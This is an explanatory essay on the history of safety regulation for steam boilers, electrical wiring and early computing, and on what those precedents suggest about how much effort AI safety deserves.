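# How earlier general-purpose technologies were made safe, and how much attention AI safety deserves

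## What general-purpose technologies are and how safety effort is measured

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of an economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are standard examples, and some economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). These technologies did harm as well as good, and societies had to decide when to start preventing the harm and how much money, labour and law to devote to it. Much of that work began only after accidents. Much AI safety work aims to start before accidents happen, since it concerns systems more capable than any that exist.

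Comparing advanced AI with earlier technologies seems to be a simple way to test whether a safety programme for it is sensible. Nobody ran a safety programme for electricity in 1830, when electricity meant batteries and laboratory demonstrations. The practical dynamo, a machine that turns motion into current, was still 37 years away. The comparison raises the question of whether it is odd to run a safety programme for advanced AI, or whether the lack of one for electricity in 1830 was a mistake.

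There may have been nothing useful to do early on to make these technologies safe. An electrical safety committee of 1830 could hardly have written rules for overhead mains or house wiring, because it would have known nothing of them. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel similarly doubts that an Englishman of 1780 could have done much to make industrialisation go well. The economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. If AI develops as energy and transport did, he expects rival suppliers to improve their systems gradually and people to deal with most problems as they appear. He argues that controlling a system has usually depended on knowing in detail how it does its job, and that money invested now will pay for more analysis later. He had said much the same in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he also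 expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late.

Hanson acknowledges that this argument assumes AI will resemble earlier technologies in how it advances and spreads. A reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, disputes that assumption and calls whether software could quickly gain overwhelming power "a huge crux". We can therefore conclude little from the comparison with 1830 until we know in which respects AI is like electricity, and how much effort actually went into making electricity and the other earlier technologies safe.

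### Which technologies count

The term "general-purpose technology" became common among economists after a paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which appeared as a working paper in 1992 and in a journal in 1995. They gave three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors, it improves over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and it makes it easier to invent new products and processes. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, which doesn't meet the criteria, with the dynamo, which does. The bulb raised output in nearly every workplace, but the gains stopped once everyone had it. The dynamo kept improving, and it let factory owners remove the belts that carried power from a central engine and rearrange their machines, which was itself an innovation. Baily and his co-authors conclude that generative AI, which produces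 text, images or computer code on request, has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, though they leave open how far it will raise productivity. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, sees AI as only beginning to emerge as one.

The number of general-purpose technologies depends on how strictly one reads the criteria. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The economic historian Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book, wondered why it included ships and the printing press but not the screw, which almost any mechanical device needs. In a later survey, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey list six identifying characteristics, including the lack of any close substitute, and accept that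 the difference between these technologies and others is "a matter of degree".

They also refuse to define general-purpose technologies by their effects on the wider economy. Their list includes lasers, which are used in astronomy, shop tills and hospitals but fitted into the existing economy with little disruption. This matters for safety because the definition doesn't mention danger either, so a fairly harmless technology can qualify, while one that can destroy a city may be too narrow to.

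That is why AI is so often compared with nuclear weapons. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses everywhere. The works mostly accept this difference but justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the mixture of civil and military uses, and the strategic advantage to whoever is ahead. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise bases the resemblance on the technologies' consequences rather than their physics.

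Nuclear power has a slightly better claim than nuclear weapons to be a general-purpose technology, but the claim is still weak. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, lists it among six general-purpose technologies that owed much to military spending. But he also reports that concerns about safety, health and the environment had stopped the expansion of American nuclear capacity by the end of the 1970s, and that utilities had regarded a reactor as "just another way to boil water". A technology with such a close substitute fails one of the tests that Bekar and colleagues set, and nuclear technology is missing from the list of 24. (Brauer (2007), in a review article, found the research in Ruttan's book as a whole too casual for its conclusions.) It seems better to treat nuclear technology as a narrow case with very large potential harms.

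Feldman and Yoon (2011) treat recombinant DNA, the technique of joining pieces of genetic material, as a general-purpose technology in itself. Bekar and his co-authors instead apply the term to biotechnology as a whole, in which recombinant DNA is one component alongside the enzymes that cut DNA and the methods for sorting the fragments. Recombinant DNA comes up in arguments about AI mainly because, like nuclear technology, it offers an example of anticipatory safety, meaning safety effort that precedes harm. Most of the older cases offer examples of reactive safety, which follows harm. Cases chosen because they were anticipatory can show that safety work can come before harm, but not how often it does.

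### Measuring safety effort

Safety effort here means the money, people, research, inspection and law that go into preventing a technology's harms. Each of the four usual ways to measure it leaves something out.

Spending is the easiest measure of safety effort to compare, but also the easiest to undercount. A testing laboratory has a budget, but when a designer chooses a thicker casing, nobody records the expense as safety spending. Counting people avoids having to adjust for old prices and foreign currencies, but requires deciding who counts as working on safety. Garfinkel put the number of people working on AI safety and governance in 2018 at probably fewer than a hundred, "depending on how you count". He meant only people concerned with very long-term effects, so an engineer making a driverless car brake more reliably would not have been included.

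A third measure is the number of publications, which depends on how the search is done. Hatz's review covers 43 works, which she found through a keyword search for English-language writing and narrowed with several exclusions. She left out, for instance, works that made no recommendations for AI and works that argued for extending existing treaties to AI weapons. Different search rules would have given a different count for the same amount of research. A count of publications also misses what firms learn from their failures but don't publish.

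The last measure is inspection and legal duties, including how many inspectors there are, how often they visit, and which rules carry a penalty. Public budgets are a poor guide to legal duties, because a duty can cost the state very little while obliging every owner of a machine to spend heavily. The text of a law also doesn't show whether anyone enforces it.

All four measure the effort that goes into safety, not whether fewer people get hurt. A large safety budget may only mean that the technology is hard to make safe.

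The safety lag is the number of years between a technology's first wide use and its first effective binding safety rule. Both dates are hard to fix. Bekar and his co-authors point out that a general-purpose technology rarely has a definite starting date. The electronic computer clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but the years between are debatable. For electricity, their own earlier book used the dynamo of 1867 as the starting point. An economic comparison they discuss starts the electrical era in 1894, and a table in Baily and colleagues puts electricity's initial impact in the early twentieth century. Starting in 1867 rather than 1894 makes the lag for the same rule 27 years longer. The later dates are better because the definition requires wide use. Deciding when a rule became effective also takes judgement, because years may pass before anyone is appointed to enforce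 it. If a binding rule arrives before wide use, the lag is negative.

The safety share is safety effort as a fraction of all effort on a technology. People quote this figure most readily, but it is meaningless unless the numerator and denominator are defined. For example, an imaginary country with a new kind of engine might spend 10 million pounds a year on research into making the engine safe.

| What stands below the line | Amount per year | Safety share |
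|---|---|---|
| All research and development on the engine | £200 million | 5% |
| All spending on building and running engines | £4 billion | 0.25% |
| Output of all the factories that use engines | £50 billion | 0.02% |

The spending is the same in every row, but the largest share is 250 times the smallest. The share also depends on what counts as safety effort. Suppose owners also spend 190 million a year on guards and inspections, which is part of the cost of running engines. Safety effort is now 200 million, or 5% of the cost of building and running engines. Two writers could both report that this country devotes 5% to engine safety, one meaning 5% of a research budget and the other 5% of a whole industry's spending. It is easy to compare the research share of one technology with the industry share of another by mistake, since old technologies left records of inspectors and new ones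 mostly have researchers.

Garfinkel also reported in 2018 that about 5% of the grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large donor, went to risks from AI. That share reflects one donor's priorities, not the fraction of AI work that went to safety.

In statistics, a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. It serves as a starting estimate for a new case. For example, if two out of six technologies turned out to need safety work before their first accident, the base rate would be one in three. If nuclear technology were then excluded from the six as not general-purpose, the rate would fall to one in five if it was one of the two, or rise to two in five if it was one of the other four. With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on which technologies count as general-purpose.

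### The steps from history to AI

The argument from history has four steps: choosing past cases, measuring the safety effort each received, comparing the harm expected from each with the harm expected from AI, and adjusting for the ways AI differs. The result is an estimate of how much safety effort AI should receive, based on how much similarly dangerous technologies received.

The choice of cases can bias a comparison before anything is measured. General-purpose technologies are by definition technologies that succeeded, so a list of them leaves out any that people abandoned as too dangerous, and it could not include one that destroyed the society compiling the list. Hindsight also hides how hard it was to tell which technologies would succeed. Bekar and his co-authors note that observers saw the potential of biotechnology early but were surprised when the computer and the internet became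 general-purpose technologies. They add that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential but never became efficient enough. Someone allocating safety money in 1830 would have faced many candidates, most of which came to nothing, while a historian sees only the ones that succeeded. A single technology can also provide several different cases. Hatz finds that some authors compare AI with the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, while others compare it with the later regulation of reactors or with arms control treaties, and the safety effort was different in each.

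Statutes and official inspectorates leave records, but informal precautions, such as a foreman's rule about who may touch a valve, usually do not. Early safety effort on old technologies was therefore probably larger than the surviving records suggest. AI safety researchers publish most of what they do, so a comparison with the old figures will make the relative effort on AI safety look larger than it is.

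Expected harm is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one in a hundred chance of a million deaths counts as 10,000 expected deaths. Comparing AI with past technologies on this measure is difficult because we have only forecasts for AI, but a record of what happened for the others. That record also shows only the harm that remained after people took precautions. A low death toll may mean that the technology was not very dangerous or that the precautions worked, and to tell which, we would need to know what would have happened without them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project is among the works Hatz reviews, makes the general point that history offers no direct counterfactuals.

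Most of the disagreement ends up being about how to adjust for differences between technologies. Fission needs rare materials and complex plant, whereas copies of an AI model spread easily once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* takes this as a reason for governance that moves as fast as software. Hanson's picture of gradual progress among many competitors is a reason to wait. There is no agreed way to weigh such considerations against each other, so a writer who adjusts freely can reach any figure. It helps to make the adjustments openly and one at a time. Hatz would add that a difference can itself be a useful finding, because people should know if a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software before they copy it.

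Even if followed carefully, the four steps measure only what earlier societies did, which may have been too little or too much. Working out what they should have done also requires an estimate of leverage, which is how much one more unit of early effort changes the eventual outcome. Electricity in 1830 had a safety share of zero, but leverage was probably close to zero too, so little was lost by not having a safety programme. Electricity is therefore a poor precedent for any technology on which early work could make a difference.

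## Steam boilers and inspection after explosions

Early safety work was more likely to be useful for steam than for electricity, because the best-known builder of steam engines foresaw the main danger. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold engines that ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson described the explosions that followed in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021.

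Writers disagree about Watt's motives and how much difference he made. Some accuse him of protecting his business from competitors, though *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the western steamboat, notes that high-pressure boilers kept killing people throughout the nineteenth century. An explosion at Greenwich in 1803 added to public distrust. According to Richard Hills's history of steam power, quoted in the blog post *why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were spreading exaggerated reports of an explosion.

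Leveson concludes that Watt's campaign, together with well-publicised accidents, delayed high-pressure steam somewhat in Britain. Watt's own part in the delay is hard to isolate, because his patent held competitors back until 1800 and early builders had to work with poor materials. High-pressure engines became standard on the Mississippi and Ohio in America anyway, because they were light, cheap and powerful enough for the strong currents.

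### Why boilers burst

A boiler bursts when the steam inside pushes harder than its weakest plate or seam can bear. On the western rivers, this often happened because the water had run low. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time, the water boiled away, and the fire then heated and weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives this as the reason explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) compares the energy in a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi to that in a pound of gunpowder, and a boat might carry six or eight boilers side by side.

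Engineers quickly learned how steam behaved in the cylinder and how strong the engine's parts had to be. They knew much less about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it, and Leveson dates a proper understanding to well after 1850. Knowledge of boilers probably lagged partly because a better engine saved its owner money every day, while a boiler gave little sign of weakness until it exploded and destroyed much of the evidence.

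Builders added safety valves, which released steam at a set pressure, and plugs of soft metal, which were supposed to melt when a boiler overheated. Explosions still kept increasing, partly because nobody understood their causes well enough to design against them. Designers had also assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but many operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices. When a boiler burst, people usually blamed the operator or owner rather than the designer.

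Low-pressure boilers may not have been safer. Langlois and colleagues cite an 1832 congressional report in which explosions of lower-pressure boilers, mostly in the East, had injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones. This comparison uses the number of injuries rather than the rate, so it doesn't prove Watt wrong.

### From the first explosion to the Act of 1852

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816, aboard the *Washington* in Ohio. The first official response came in 1817, when, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts, a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The council passed this on to the state legislature, which ignored it.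 A committee of the British Parliament recommended frequent boiler inspections the same year, also without result. Much of what Congress required in 1852 had therefore been proposed 35 years earlier.

Alabama passed the first state inspection law in 1826, and Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin followed within about a decade. These laws covered only travel within each state, so they did almost nothing about boats that crossed state lines. Congress could regulate those boats, as the Supreme Court had confirmed in 1824 in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, a case about a steamboat monopoly. That year the steamboat *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines, but the proposal failed. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one safety bill, said he had never had an accident while travelling and always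 asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, and he agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted applied science. The experiments were expected to cost about $1,500, and historians regard the funding as the first federal research grant. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work. One committee built a small boiler with glass walls to watch the water, and a larger iron one for harsher trials. The committee also blew up boilers in a quarry. A second committee measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

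The experiments disproved several popular theories. The committee found that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which some people believed then exploded. It also found that pumping cold water into a very hot boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further, whereas others had believed the water turned instantly into explosive steam. A slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. The soft-metal plugs had a hidden fault, because steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy and changed its melting point.

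The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837, and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Few people on the rivers read the findings, because the printer produced only 500 copies besides the version in the Institute's journal. River engineers had a better chance to read them in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. For most of that time, the obstacle was that existing research had not been passed on.

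Congress finally acted after the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the rivers, exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the death toll at 81, while Langlois and colleagues put it at 151. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, and the House now agreed to what became the first federal safety regulation.

The Act of 1838 required boiler inspections every six months but didn't specify what inspectors should check. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat they examined, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have made it easier for victims to sue. Few did, partly because steamboat owners often had no money to pay damages.

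The U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law on 30 August 1852. Each main port now had one inspector for hulls and another for boilers, and a passenger steamer had to satisfy both to get its papers. At least once a year, the inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water and pumping it to well above its working pressure. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 psi. The inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. They also had to check that the boilers would get enough water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which addressed the danger at the dock. The government now paid for inspections, and the inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots.

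The safety lag for American passenger steamboats was therefore about 27 years from 1825, when traffic began to grow rapidly, or 36 years from the first fatal explosion. If the Act of 1838 had been effective, the lag from 1825 would have been only 13 years.

### How much the Act achieved

The standard history is John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. In Burke's account, Americans at first trusted boat owners to make travel safe out of self-interest. When this failed, public anger and pressure from scientists and engineers led Congress to adopt increasingly effective regulation. Leveson relies on Burke when she writes that the 1852 law corrected the problems with steamboat boilers.

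Langlois and colleagues tested the premise that the unregulated system was failing. Earlier historians had counted explosions and deaths but not how much people travelled. Langlois and his co-authors used new series that Denault had compiled for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. He had corrected the accident records against directories of lost vessels and updated earlier estimates of person-miles, where one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Multiplying their yearly accident rates by the miles travelled gives these averages:

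| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 3.4 | 18 | 38 | 196 |
| 1847–1851 | 13.6 | 163 | 8.7 | 105 |
| 1853–1860 | 5.9 | 72 | 2.3 | 28 |

Between the first two periods, a traveller's risk of dying in an explosion fell by almost half per mile, but total miles travelled rose 17-fold, so deaths per year rose ninefold. Newspaper readers of 1850 were therefore right that explosions were killing more people than ever, even though steamboats were becoming safer, as Langlois and his co-authors say. They add that the death rate was of the same order of magnitude as that of motoring for much of the twentieth century.

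To separate the law's effect from this trend, they ran a regression on the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles. The explanatory variables were time, the average age of the fleet, how many people the boats carried, and an indicator for the years after 1852. The coefficient on that indicator was −1.049, which means the explosion rate was about 65% lower than the other variables would predict. For deaths it was −1.755, or about 83% lower. A similar indicator for the Act of 1838 was never statistically significant. When they moved the 1852 break to 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, and when they moved it to 1854 or 1856, the effect was weaker. A model designed for counts of events also found a significant fall after the 1852 Act.

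They then projected the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the law. For 1853 the projection was 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles, against an actual rate of 2.2. For 1860 the projection was 3.7, while the actual rate was still 2.2. If the trend had continued at the same pace, the rate would have fallen to 2.2 without the law in the mid-1860s. This suggests that the Act brought the improvement forward by about ten years.

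These estimates are uncertain because the comparison has only eight years of data after the Act, and several improvements arrived at nearly the same time. In the years just before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that fed the boilers even when the boat was standing still. Glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends also came into use around 1850. These improvements may explain some of the fall after 1852, although the Act probably sped up their adoption by requiring gauges and a constant supply of water. The early danger may also be overstated, because the mileage printed for 1830, the worst year, is identical to that for 1828 even though tonnage had grown by more than a quarter.

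Bernhardt is more sceptical about the inspectors. He says Denault's doctoral thesis, the source of the same data, found that the inspection service had no demonstrable effect on the rate of deaths and injuries. That conflicts with the paper Denault wrote with Langlois and Kimenyi. Bernhardt also argues that histories based on statutes and official reports make the service look more successful than it was. He estimates that boats were operating at more than 200 psi by the mid-1850s. If so, some were running at nearly twice the legal limit.

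His main example is the Evans safety guard, a device that used a fusible alloy to warn of an overheating boiler. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855, though it apparently did not work well. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and had forced the inspection service to abandon them by the early 1860s. A binding rule can reduce accidents overall and still require equipment that doesn't help.

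Langlois and his co-authors suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their results give this little support. They identify 1849, when the Patent Office report came out, as a turning point in public understanding, yet their regression shows no significant break in 1850. The evidence that inspection improved safety is stronger, at least for the first few years.

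The data also help explain why Congress acted when it did. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports seven boiler explosions with more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law passed. The series for the western rivers implies only about 240 deaths from explosions in all of 1852, so the larger figure, if correct, must include other waters or other causes. White argues that fear of sudden, random death produced the regulation, and rejects Burke's idea that Americans had changed their general view of government. White's explanation fits the timing better, because each step followed a disaster while the risk per mile was falling.

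### Boilers on land

The Act of 1852 did not cover boilers in factories, mills or locomotives. Insurers were the first to organise inspections of many of these. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after an explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana*. Design World credits its inspectors with setting high standards for building and maintaining boilers. The company had an interest in preventing explosions because it had to pay for the damage, and fire insurers later had the same interest in safe electrical wiring. However, it had no authority over owners who chose not to buy insurance.

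In March 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published Hartford's records for the previous year, which list 170 explosions in the United States and 259 deaths. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a code for testing boilers in 1884, but accidents continued. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and caused a public outcry. Through ASME's efforts, American authorities eventually adopted uniform boiler codes. Land boilers waited at least half a century longer for these codes than passenger steamboats did for effective inspection.

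Britain enforced high standards earlier than the United States, in the late nineteenth century, and its explosions fell dramatically. Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people and probably more boilers, and its figure includes the Brockton disaster. But even without Brockton, its death toll was 23 times Britain's, so differences in size can hardly explain the whole gap. How much enforcement contributed is uncertain without a count of the boilers in each country.

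Federal inspection of locomotives began only in the 1910s. In *Running Out of Steam*, Aldrich (2007) examined the inspectors' claim that they had made locomotives safer and found written evidence that they sharply reduced defects through the 1920s.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson told this history as a warning to software engineers, first in 1992 and again in a 1994 version of the paper. Computers were beginning to control aircraft, medical machines and nuclear reactors. She compared software to the early boiler because hardware had improved rapidly, like the steam engine, while the methods for writing reliable software lagged behind. Programmers were also adopting safety techniques without testing the assumptions behind them.

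One such technique was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the answer. Engineers had borrowed it from hardware, where identical parts wear out at random and rarely fail together. But programmers working separately can make the same mistake, and experiments had cast doubt on whether their versions fail independently. Leveson compared such methods to the boiler safety devices that failed because their designers did not understand what caused explosions.

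She advised keeping critical software simple and not relying on it alone. She contrasted a Canadian reactor's shutdown program, which had about 6,000 lines of code, with a British system of 100,000 lines that mixed shutdown with ordinary control. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware safety locks because they trusted the software, and patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She also wanted people who write critical software to be better trained and to meet minimum levels of competence. But she warned that badly written standards could lock in unproven methods, just as the Treasury had locked in the Evans guard.

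The comparison between steam boilers and software is strongest on how people behave. Owners of both had reasons to bypass safety measures, and both industries blamed operators for design faults. The comparison is weaker on testing. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure has a margin of safety, and inspectors could apply the same test to every steamboat's boiler. Software has no equivalent margin, because a program can handle thousands of cases correctly and fail on the next one.

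The steamboat data also weaken Leveson's argument that safety depends on scientific understanding. Explosions per mile fell for decades while most river engineers knew little of the science. They had learned from experience that low water led to explosions, though not why, and the doctor pump solved the problem without a theory. Learning this way took many accidents, each of which killed a limited number of people. Leveson notes that even a few accidents could be disastrous in computer-controlled systems, a concern that also arises with AI. Her case for doing the science first is therefore stronger for reactor software than it was for steamboat boilers.

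## How insurers and industry set safety standards for electricity and computing

The Hartford company could set terms only for boiler owners who chose to buy its insurance. Fire insurers had more power over electric wiring, because many owners of mills and shops held a fire policy before the first wires went in and did not want to lose it. American insurers backed a testing laboratory in 1894 and issued a national wiring code in 1897, which states and cities later made law. An authoritative warning about computing appeared as early as 1970, and insurers began selling policies specific to computing in the late 1990s, but they have had much less influence on how people build software.

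### Why an insurer would pay for safety

Suppose a fire insurer covers 1,000 mills, each with a 2% chance per year of a fire that costs $50,000. It would expect 20 fires and $1 million in claims a year. If better wiring halves the risk, claims fall by $500,000 a year, so the insurer could spend $100,000 a year on tests and inspectors and still come out $400,000 ahead. Each mill would gain only $500 a year from the same improvement, too little for any one owner to fund research on wiring. The insurer can find out what is safe, publish it as a code, charge less to owners who follow it and refuse to cover those who don't.

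Groups of insurers, rather than single companies, funded the electrical work, probably because rivals could use the same code without paying for it. Insurance also gives owners less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than this carelessness adds. These efforts can include making the owner pay the first part of any loss, or rejecting a claim if the owner broke the policy's terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the idea. But he acknowledges failures documented by critics, such as insurers underpricing a risk to win customers.

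Insurers were working to reduce fire damage long before electricity. According to the Institute for Law & AI, fire insurers in Philadelphia improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged owners to build in brick as the city grew tenfold in the 1700s.

### Overhead wires and rival currents

When Thomas Edison presented his light bulb in 1879, he claimed that electric lighting carried no danger of fire. By 1881 one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills.

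The danger outdoors was electrocution. Companies in New York hung high-voltage lighting wires alongside telegraph lines, so a fallen or frayed wire could put a deadly current where nobody expected it. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street while a crowd watched. The New York Tribune that year called electric wires "a fearful source of death". *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity* (Jones, 2024) compares the Tribune's article with criticism of AI companies today.

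According to *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022), New York's electric companies then went to court to block regulation, but public anger was too strong, and the city made them bury their power lines. Most of the city's electrical system was shut off for this work for a short period in 1889 and 1890, and New Yorkers celebrated the New Year mostly by the light of candles and gas lamps.

Edison used the deaths against his competitors. His company sold direct current, which flows one way, while rivals such as George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses many times a second and is easier to send over long distances. Edison called alternating currents "as unnecessary as they are dangerous" and wanted to prohibit them. He opposed burying the wires, arguing that this would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. Gas companies also encouraged fear of electricity,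 although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones.

At the same voltage, alternating current is more likely than direct current to stop the heart, so Clarke and Cooke oversimplify when they say neither was inherently more dangerous. But they are right that high-voltage lines of either kind belonged underground, and a ban on alternating current would have left Edison's own overhead wires in place.

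Britain had fewer dramatic accidents, but public worry about fire was enough to prompt early action. According to Clarke and Cooke, Parliament asked the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians in 1882 for rules to prevent fires from electric lighting, and these became the basis of the British wiring code.

### A laboratory and a national code

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, published some of the first American rules for electrical installations in 1881. Owners who followed such rules and used approved products paid less for fire insurance.

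Insurers next backed the testing of electrical products. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where about 160,000 bulbs lit the grounds at night and no major electrical fire broke out. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, two regional associations of fire underwriters then backed him in opening a small laboratory above a fire patrol station. He ran the first test on 24 March 1894, with two employees and $350 of equipment. Even with wages included, this was a small sum compared with the losses that testing might prevent. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, and in 1898 it published a list of approved devices and fittings.

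Agreeing on a single electrical code took longer because too many groups were writing their own. In 1893 C. M. Goddard of the New England Insurance Exchange brought together inspectors from insurance boards in the United States and Canada, who published a national set of wiring rules. Mike Holt Enterprises, an electrical training company, describes the code up to this point as entirely a project of fire insurers. The electric light companies had their own rules. By 1896 the country had five incompatible codes, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. This made it hard to manufacture for a national market or train electricians, so the industry had its own commercial reasons to want a single code. Most inspectors still worked for insurers, since government inspectors were rare.

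Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, organised a meeting in New York in March 1896 for delegates including representatives of insurers, electrical engineers and architects. They met at the headquarters of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which had issued its boiler-testing code 12 years earlier. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules show that the delegates intended to have a code enforced as well as written. They voted unanimously to recommend the resulting code to their associations. It appeared in 1897 as the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*.

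The Code became law only where a state, county or city adopted it. IEEE's *National electric code*, a guide from the engineers' professional body, reports that the great majority of states now require some edition of it. ESFI, an electrical safety charity, says all 50 do. The two sources probably differ in how they count states that leave the decision to cities and counties. Insurers still reinforce the rules by grading how strictly each community enforces its building codes and setting premiums accordingly.

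If wide use of electricity began in 1894, the Code followed only three years later. The safety lag in the strict sense was longer because the Code was not yet law, but owners who needed fire insurance had good reason to comply anyway. It is much less certain how many fires and deaths the Code prevented. Estimating that would require accident rates per wired building before and after each city adopted the Code, like the steamboat rates that Denault compiled. The mill fires of 1881 show how dangerous early wiring was, but a single count cannot show an improvement without a later one to compare. The evidence that the electrical rules worked is therefore weaker than the evidence for the Steamboat Act of 1852, even though the electrical rules have lasted longer.

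### What Clarke and Cooke infer for AI

Clarke and Cooke warn that they spent only about two weeks on their historical post, that neither has a background in history, and that Clarke thinks the post more likely than not contains an important error. They wrote it in April 2022 and published it as a draft that December because they would otherwise never have published it.

They expect the first AI accidents that cause deaths or serious economic damage to open the way for regulation, as the deaths in New York did. The resulting rules could target the company or product in the news instead of the underlying cause, so they recommend preparing proposals before a crisis. They also warn that firms will use accidents to push for rules that hurt their competitors, as Edison did.

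Edison's company trained many of the first electricians and wrote manuals that other firms copied. Clarke and Cooke conclude from this that experts have the most influence on a technology's rules before its institutions settle, and that AI experts should get involved early. But Edison's case is mixed evidence, because he was involved early and was famous, yet still failed to keep alternating current out of the market.

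Some of their comparisons are looser. They suggest that household electricity meters and fuse boxes, which measure and limit consumption, make similar controls on the computing power used for AI easier to imagine. But a fuse protects the house from its own overloaded wires, whereas a limit on computing power would be meant to stop the finished system from harming other people. They also cite Britain's Central Electricity Board, which built a national grid and brought the country up to the best American practice within nine years, as proof that regulation doesn't have to slow innovation. The grid was mainly a public investment programme, so it doesn't show much about safety rules.

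The paper cites insurers' role in writing the electrical code to suggest that groups outside government and the AI industry could also influence AI safety. Computing is a more recent test of that idea.

### Why security came late to computing

An early warning about computer security came in 1970, when a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the risks of letting many people share a computer that held secrets. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired the task force, and its report is usually called the Ware report. The task force concluded that existing technology could not secure a system open to users without security clearance. It treated security as a problem of designing the whole system, including hardware, software, staff and procedures. Like the Franklin Institute's boiler reports, the Ware report had few readers at first, in its case because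 the Pentagon kept it classified until 1975.

The early internet mostly connected researchers who trusted one another, and its basic protocols had no general way to check who had sent a message. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between machines by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed to a halt. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, began as a guess.

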